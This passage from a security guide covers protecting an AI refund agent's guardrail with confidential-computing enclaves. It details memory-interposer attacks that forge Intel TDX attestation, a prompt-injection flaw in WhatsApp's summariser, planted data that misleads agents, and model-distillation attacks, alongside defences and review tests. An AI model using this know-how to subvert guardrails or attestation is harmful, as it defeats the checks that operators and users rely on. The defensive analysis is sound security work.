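The parts for DDRop cost 159 dollars per board in a batch of ten, excluding assembly labour. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory bus, which a careful operator might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The researchers have published the design.

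#### Intel TDX

Each TDX virtual machine has a page table that says which physical memory each of its addresses refers to. Intel's TDX module manages this table and keeps it encrypted with the virtual machine's own key, so the hypervisor can't alter it. The attacker gets around this with a virtual machine of their own:

1. The attacker leaves carefully chosen data in a page of memory, encrypted with that virtual machine's key.
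2. The hypervisor gives the page to the TDX module as a new part of the same machine's page table.
3. The TDX module writes empty entries to clear the page, and the interposer discards those writes.
4. The old data decrypts into page-table entries, and the attacker's machine can now reach any physical address.

These steps worked every time. What the attacker can do next depends on which of two integrity modes the server uses. Logical integrity is the default, and cryptographic integrity is an optional mode that also detects memory changes made with the wrong key.

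| Result | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's memory | Yes | Not shown |
| Turn on debug mode in another virtual machine | Yes, with a 50% chance per attempt | No |
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own machine | Yes | Yes |

Each attempt has a 50% chance of success because the attacker can overwrite the victim's settings but doesn't have the victim's key. The new contents therefore decrypt to random bits, and the single bit that controls debugging comes out as "on" half the time. If failures don't crash the victim, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 87.5%. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original ciphertext, which leaves the victim running with its attestation unchanged.

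The forged measurement is the more worrying result for a remote verifier, because no setting prevents it. The attacker starts a modified program and overwrites its recorded measurement with the measurement of a genuine program. The record belongs to the attacker's own virtual machine, so the overwrite uses the correct key and even cryptographic integrity checks don't detect it. The processor then signs the false measurement. If the shop had rented an Intel server, its office program would send the payment credential to a guardrail that approves everything.

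#### AMD SEV-SNP

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's servers but claim the forged attestation only for TDX.

In principle, an attacker could still use stale memory to roll back the shop's refund count. The hypervisor would have the page that holds the count moved to another address, wait for ten refunds, and then have the page moved back while the interposer discards the writes. The first address would still hold the old copy, so the guardrail would continue from the old count. Nobody has reported this exact attack. The ledger in the shop's office would expose it, because the guardrail would submit a version number that the ledger had already accepted.

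### Why one stolen key threatens other machines

An attacker can impersonate the server that the shop rents without touching it, using a key extracted from any Intel server of their own, if they can redirect the connection. Many verifiers will accept the stolen key because they trust any genuine chip with current firmware, as Contrast did. Software attacks such as XCA's Mior can also forge reports, but TEE.fail doesn't depend on a mistake in the vendor's code, so keeping machines updated doesn't prevent it. Intel can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft.

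*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to attestation, which certifies which code is running but not where the machine is. This matters most when the person relying on an enclave isn't the one renting it. For example, a bank may know that its server is in a reputable data centre, but its customers can't check.

Systems that share a secret among many enclaves are especially exposed. The Secret network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, gives all the computers that validate its transactions the same master key. Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to extract one node's private key, which was enough to obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data. A company that ships one encrypted model to hundreds of customers' data centres takes a similar risk. A single customer with an interposer could get the weights, and no later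 update could undo the leak.

### The dispute over physical access

Neither AMD nor Intel treats these attacks as flaws in its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel gave the same reason for not issuing a vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to its 2021 paper. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. SC Media reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

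The researchers object that customers buy enclaves for protection from the operator, who has physical access to the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get the brief access that DDRop needs: rogue technicians and contractors, someone who handles the server during delivery, and a government that compels the owner to cooperate.

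Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors design server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but some blockchain networks let anybody join with a machine at home, as long as it passes attestation. The systems they broke included BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars of Ethereum transactions a month.

The manufacturers are right that their technical documents gave warning. Intel's 2021 paper lists the missing protections in a table. But the same paper introduces the technology by saying that hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", which would have misled any customer who believed it. TEE.fail is also one of the simple physical attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to address.

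An enclave still makes theft harder for a remote intruder who has taken over the provider's software, or for an administrator who never enters the building. It gives the shop little protection if the provider, as a company, decides to attack its customer.

### Remedies

#### Detection and stronger settings

A server can check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Battering RAM passes this check because its board behaves normally until the machine has started, as Shen and Qin also note. Johnson and colleagues wrote that no hardware they could add would detect such overlaps within SGX's protected memory while the machine runs. A check for overlapping addresses also cannot detect an interposer that only observes memory traffic or drops writes, because neither creates an overlap.

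Intel recommends cryptographic integrity on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. It is worth turning on, since it also blocks DDRop's route to debug mode, but it can't restore freshness or stop anyone from reading repeated ciphertexts.

#### Trusting only known machines

For now, a better defence is to accept reports only from machines guarded by someone trustworthy. Intel's certificate ties each key to one chip, so even a stolen key identifies the chip it came from. The verifier can check that chip against a list of the guarded machines.

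In *TEE Anchor*, the organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip, which the verifier checks after the normal attestation. This added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The organization can withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

Intel is developing its own version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel moderator Benny_Intel announces a first tool that extracts the machine identities these statements need. On AMD, the alternative signing key for cloud providers already shows which provider a report came from.

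Rezabek and colleagues instead use the machine's Trusted Platform Module. The cloud provider certifies this chip, which measures the same start-up software that the enclave's report covers. The verifier then checks that the two sets of measurements agree. Their prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google's cloud. AMD's reports don't cover software loaded after launch, so the method wouldn't yet work on the shop's server. According to *TEE Anchor*, such a chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report and has its own weaknesses.

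The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may visit a site to confirm a machine's location, and adding a machine to the register takes a majority vote. This is slower than issuing a certificate, but it doesn't rely solely on the operator's claim about where its machines are.

All these methods stop an attacker who answers from a machine at home, but not a technician inside the approved data centre. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because a large provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That seems reasonable for a shop's refunds, but less so for model weights that a government might want, since a court order can override a company's interest in its reputation.

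#### Requiring enclaves from several vendors

Requiring attestation from both Intel and NVIDIA did not stop the TEE.fail attack, because nothing tied the two reports to the same computer.

Using chips from two vendors helps more when separate companies run the machines and both machines must approve each action. The payment company could require two signatures on each refund, one from an Intel server at one provider and one from an AMD server at another. A technician at either provider could then block refunds but not issue them. This doesn't help keep the fraud classifier secret, because both servers would need a full copy and a thief could attack whichever was easier.

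#### New memory encryption

Only a change to the memory encryption would remove the cause, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't make this change with a microcode update. In the meantime, programmers can mask some secrets in software, as they do against ciphertext side channels. One scheme, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, stores a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data. It doesn't protect against dropped writes, and it doubles the memory the data needs. That is acceptable for a signing key but would increase the classifier's memory from 16 gigabytes to 32.

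Researchers have proposed hardware that would restore freshness at server scale. Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *SecScale*, replace the single tree of counters with many smaller structures of checksums. The processor uses data as soon as it arrives and verifies it afterwards, which hides much of the delay. Sunny et al. report that their design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative. *SecDDR* (2022) focuses on the connection between processor and memory module, and leaves out attacks inside the chips because those are much harder to carry out. Both are research designs that would require new processors or memory modules, so servers already in use would stay vulnerable.

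## Reviewing a deployment for what isolation does not cover

Even if nobody breaks into the sandbox or the enclave, the shop can pay a fraudulent refund, because the guardrail may misjudge a request or receive false information. The cloud provider may also stop the guardrail, leaving an honest customer without a refund. None of these failures changes the attestation report, so a reviewer has to look for them separately.

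### How often an intact guardrail is wrong

Jin and colleagues built a prototype that proves to users that a guardrail processed an answer, and they also measured how accurate their guardrails were. For unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 (the share of flagged messages that were unsafe) and a recall of 0.54 (the share of unsafe messages that it flagged).

Suppose it screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. It catches about 54 and misses 46. If its precision stays at 0.59, it flags about 92 messages in total, and about 38 of those are false alarms.

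The real number of false alarms would probably be higher. Precision depends on how common unsafe messages are, and the published figures imply that they made up about 23% of the test set, not 10%. The guardrail recognised 89% of safe messages as safe, so it wrongly flagged 11%. At that rate, 900 safe messages would produce 99 false alarms, and only about one in three flagged messages would be unsafe. A company that chooses a guardrail for its published precision could get more false alarms than it expects if most of its messages are harmless.

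Loki, the fact-checking guardrail, caught 81% of false statements but also flagged 39% of true ones.

The shop should therefore test its fraud classifier on its own past requests, in their normal proportions, and choose the threshold based on what each kind of mistake costs. With the error rates above, 46 missed frauds could cost up to 9,200 dollars. If a false alarm costs 5 dollars in staff time, 99 of them cost 495 dollars. In that case, the shop should lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

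### Whether to publish a guardrail

Publishing a guardrail's code lets people study it before trying to evade it. But users can't interpret the guardrail's measurement unless they can read the code, and keeping it secret does little to protect them from a dishonest developer who already has a copy. Publication also lets researchers compare guardrails on shared benchmarks and look for weaknesses, which helps users who can't judge the code.

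Meta takes a middle course with WhatsApp's Private Processing. It publishes hashes of the models and prompts but shows the contents only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), a review of the service by the security company NCC Group, suggests also leaving copies with a third party so that someone could prove what had been running if a dispute arose later. The shop can publish its 200-dollar rule without making it less effective, but its list of suspicious phrases would be much less useful if published.

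### Harm through permitted actions

A reviewer should calculate how much damage an agent could do while obeying every rule. An agent that issues ten 200-dollar refunds an hour can refund 48,000 dollars a day. If the shop normally refunds 1,500 dollars a day, a daily cap of 3,000 dollars at the payment company would reduce the worst case by 94% without affecting ordinary business.

Checking the order of an agent's tool calls doesn't fully solve the problem. Duddu and colleagues point out that an agent can make the expected calls with the wrong data. In one of their examples, an agent collects product reviews, summarises them and emails the summary. Someone could distort the summary by planting a false review. The agent would still call the right tools and email the right person, and no policy can specify the summary's text in advance.

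Bakos Lang and colleagues consider guardrails an extra layer of defence at best, and recommend limiting what a model can do. An application might reduce a model's permissions when the model reads text from an untrusted source. For example, the shop could require staff approval for refunds above 50 dollars whenever the agent has read an attachment.

WhatsApp's summariser has no tools, so an attacker can only make it write a bad summary, but that can still be harmful. Before Meta fixed the flaw, someone who joined a group chat late could write a message that made the summariser include a link, and a member who tapped the link would send earlier messages to the attacker.

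### False inputs from the host

An enclave depends on its host for devices, network traffic and often the time, and the host can fake all of them. In WhatsApp's case, the hypervisor could have attached extra network cards to a confidential VM. The VM would have switched them on, which could have let private data leak. Meta fixed this too.

For each input, a reviewer should ask who other than the host can vouch for it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, NCC Group's review of Google's private AI service (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Google runs an internal time service with cryptographic protection against forged messages. For the shop, the payment company can vouch for the time, the price of an order and earlier refunds, and a delivery company can confirm that a parcel arrived. Nobody can vouch for a customer's claim that the lamp inside was broken, and a signature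 on the complaint would only show who sent it.

### Refusal of service

The host schedules the enclave and carries its traffic, so it can delay or stop both. Bakos Lang and colleagues treat the availability of WhatsApp's service as outside Meta's assurances because it depends on several independent companies. The shop can at least notice an outage quickly if its office program sends the guardrail a test request every few minutes.

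A delay can be worse than an outage. The host could hold a signed refund instruction for a week and deliver it after the shop has sent the customer a replacement. The guardrail should therefore put an expiry time in each instruction, and the payment company should check it against its own clock.

Outsiders can also block a service. Anderson and colleagues found that a malicious app could use up a victim's quota of certificates for the relay that hides users' IP addresses from Google. The library that handles Google's encrypted connections also didn't limit queued messages. The reviewers rated the overall risk low and noted that these flaws didn't affect privacy. A customer could similarly tie up the shop's classifier by sending thousands of very long complaints. Limits on complaint length and on attempts per customer would help.

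### Copying a model through its answers

An enclave can hide a model's weights, but the model's answers have to leave the enclave. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them. This is called model extraction or, for language models, often distillation. *Let Them Steal* (2026) traces the research to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 reconstructed models from their answers. It also cites 2024 work in which Carlini and colleagues extracted parts of commercial language models.

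According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to copy its abilities by distillation. Fortune (2026) reports this as an allegation. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so if the traffic was evenly spread, a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would have blocked none of it.

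A query limit is also a poor measure of what an attacker can learn. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four extraction methods with 100 to 10,000 queries. With more queries, one method's copy stayed about as capable, one improved slightly and two got worse. The first two copies also resembled the original much less closely at 10,000 queries. Which questions the attacker asks and how they train the copy seem to matter as much as the number of answers. Lowering a limit from 10,000 queries to 1,000 might therefore not make the copy any worse.

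Single queries are hard to recognise as part of an attack because each can look like normal use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues that providers should instead look for patterns across many requests over time.

Providers can also reveal less in each answer. As *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains, an attacker learns more per query from scores and probabilities than from a bare label, though with more queries they can still sometimes copy the model from labels alone. The shop should tell customers only whether it has approved a refund, not the fraud score.

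Rate limits suit the shop better than a chatbot company, because the shop's honest customers rarely need many attempts. If the shop accepts only three requests per order, someone collecting 500 answers to copy the classifier has to place 167 orders. But a fraudster can profit without a copy by finding one wording that passes, and three attempts may be enough for that.

### What auditors found in private AI services

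*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits' full report on WhatsApp, covers much more than the attestation flaws described earlier. The team spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review and found no sign that Meta could read users' messages during processing or keep them afterwards. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. The other eight were low-severity or informational.

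One of the serious problems, now fixed, was that the servers running the language models didn't check the GPU's attestation, so a confidential VM might have sent private messages to a GPU without protection.

Another problem lay outside the enclaves, in the anonymous tokens that WhatsApp gives users so that Meta can't pick out one person's requests. A malicious server could have given a chosen user a unique public key, recognised the token made with it, and directed that user's requests to a compromised machine. Meta fixed this before launch but left some smaller leaks open, such as the length of the model's output.

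Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on the same service and found 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16. The two teams rated similar flaws quite differently:

| Flaw | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| The app trusted the firmware version in the report | High | Low |
| Approval of an old software image never expired | Informational | Medium |
| The app could mistake approval of one kind of software for another | High | Low |

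Counting serious findings is therefore a poor way to compare services that different companies have audited.

The teams also describe WhatsApp's public record of approved software differently. Hess and colleagues call it an append-only ledger, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Cloudflare signed and published the approvals and didn't appear to keep them in a log whose hashes would expose later changes. If they are right, users have to trust Cloudflare more than they would with an append-only ledger.

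In Google's service, the user's phone relies on Google's central control system, Borg Prime, to check the servers' attestations. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against rogue employees but not against Google itself, which could approve a modified server that copies users' data. They consider this weakness unavoidable because Google also builds the chips that run the models. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

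Smaller services have had more basic problems. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public registry that checks several providers' attestations every day. In May 2026, it reported that some models offered by RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, where a start-up script installed a key that let the operator log in. The measurement covered this script, so the attestation was valid even though the operator could access the machine. The registry also describes how a client program for another provider, NEAR AI, detected that a user who had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 was given a Qwen model without being told.

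In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) found a similar weakness in a service called Venice. The gateway that decrypts users' prompts ran a development system and built its own code at start-up, so the measurement didn't identify the exact code it was running.

A reader should look at an audit's scope before its findings. Hess and colleagues didn't examine physical attacks, the chip makers' firmware, or attempts to get around WhatsApp's guardrails by prompt injection. Anderson and colleagues excluded Google's AMD-based enclave platform and the phone apps.

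### Tests for a review

Trail of Bits writes that negative testing, which checks what happens when a component misbehaves, could have caught many of WhatsApp's problems. This table applies the idea to the shop. The reviewer should use the payment company's test system or a test credential with a very low cap.

| Claim | Evidence to demand | Test to run | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the approved policy gets the credential | The expected measurement and a reproducible build | Alter one byte of the policy and restart the guardrail | The office program sends the credential |
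| Without a timely verdict, there is no refund | The code for errors, timeouts and expiry | Withhold the verdict, then deliver it a day late | The payment company pays |
| Nothing can bypass the guardrail | A list of everyone and everything with a payment credential | Call the payment company directly from the agent's machine, using anything the agent can read | The refund goes through |
| The refund count is current | The design of the ledger or counter | Replay old state: make ten refunds, restore the earlier disk and restart | An eleventh refund in the same hour |
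| The host can't change the time | The source of the guardrail's clock | Move the host's clock forward an hour | The limit resets early |
| The firmware is recent | The minimum versions and the date of the last review | Present an outdated firmware version | The office program sends the credential |
| The report belongs to this connection | An analysis of the protocol | Replay an old report, then relay a new one from another machine | The office program accepts either |
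| The verdicts are accurate enough | Error rates on the shop's own requests | Run past cases with known outcomes | More fraud passes than the shop has agreed to accept |
| Copying the classifier is slow | The limits on attempts and the contents of each reply | Send many varied requests from several accounts | No limit or alert stops them |
| Staff notice an outage | Records of earlier alerts | Suspend the guardrail for ten minutes | Nobody reacts |

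A system can pass some of these tests for the wrong reason, so the reviewer should first confirm that an ordinary refund works. Changing a random byte of a Wasm file may make the file invalid, and the guardrail would then fail to start even if nobody checked its measurement. Changing the limit from 20,000 to 20,001 cents is a better test because it normally alters a single byte and leaves the module working.

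To test the firmware version check, the reviewer can temporarily raise the required version so that the current firmware counts as outdated. An old report from an outdated machine would not test this check, because the office program should reject the report for its old challenge. To catch WhatsApp's mistake, the reviewer should also give the version check a certificate for old firmware with a report that lists a new firmware version.

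For the direct call, the reviewer should use an order that qualifies for a refund and confirm that the payment company refused the call because the caller had no valid credential. If it refused only because someone had already refunded the order, the agent might still be able to bypass the guardrail for other orders.

### What three versions of the refund agent may claim

Suppose the shop rents its server and considers three versions. The first runs the rules in a Wasm sandbox and keeps the credential in a separate process, with no enclave. The second puts the whole guardrail in a confidential VM but leaves the agent outside. The third also gives the agent its own confidential VM.

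| Claim | Wasm only | One enclave | Two enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in the rules can't expose the credential | Yes, barring a further flaw in the operating system or processor | Same | Same |
| The agent can't pay a refund that the guardrail refused | Yes, unless it takes over the server | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's administrators can't change the rules or copy the credential | No | Yes, against software attacks that AMD has fixed | Same |
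| Restoring an old disk doesn't reset the hourly limit | No | Only with the ledger in the office | Same |
| The cloud provider can't read customers' messages in the agent's memory | No | No | Yes, against software attacks that AMD has fixed |
| The agent can't send data past the guardrail, even with the provider's help | No | No | Only with firmware like Airlock's |
| A technician with access to the hardware can't steal the credential | No | No | No |
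| Every refund is justified | No | No | No |
| The provider can't stop refunds | No | No | No |

The Wasm-only version lets the shop run another company's rules without giving that company's code the payment credential. The shop shouldn't call this version tamper-proof, because the provider's administrators can change anything on the server.

With one enclave, the shop can also tell its payment company that it checks the guardrail's software before releasing the credential. The shop should say when it last reviewed the minimum firmware versions, since a new attack can suddenly make that claim out of date.

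The second enclave mainly protects customers' privacy, but the provider of the rented language model still receives whatever the agent sends it. The shop therefore can't promise that nobody else reads customers' messages. The shop also can't promise that the agent has no second network connection, because Airlock's firmware doesn't run on AMD servers.

The shop may make these claims only if its system passes the corresponding tests. For example, if the office program releases the credential after the one-byte change, an administrator can run altered rules with the credential. The second and third versions then protect the refunds no better than the first.
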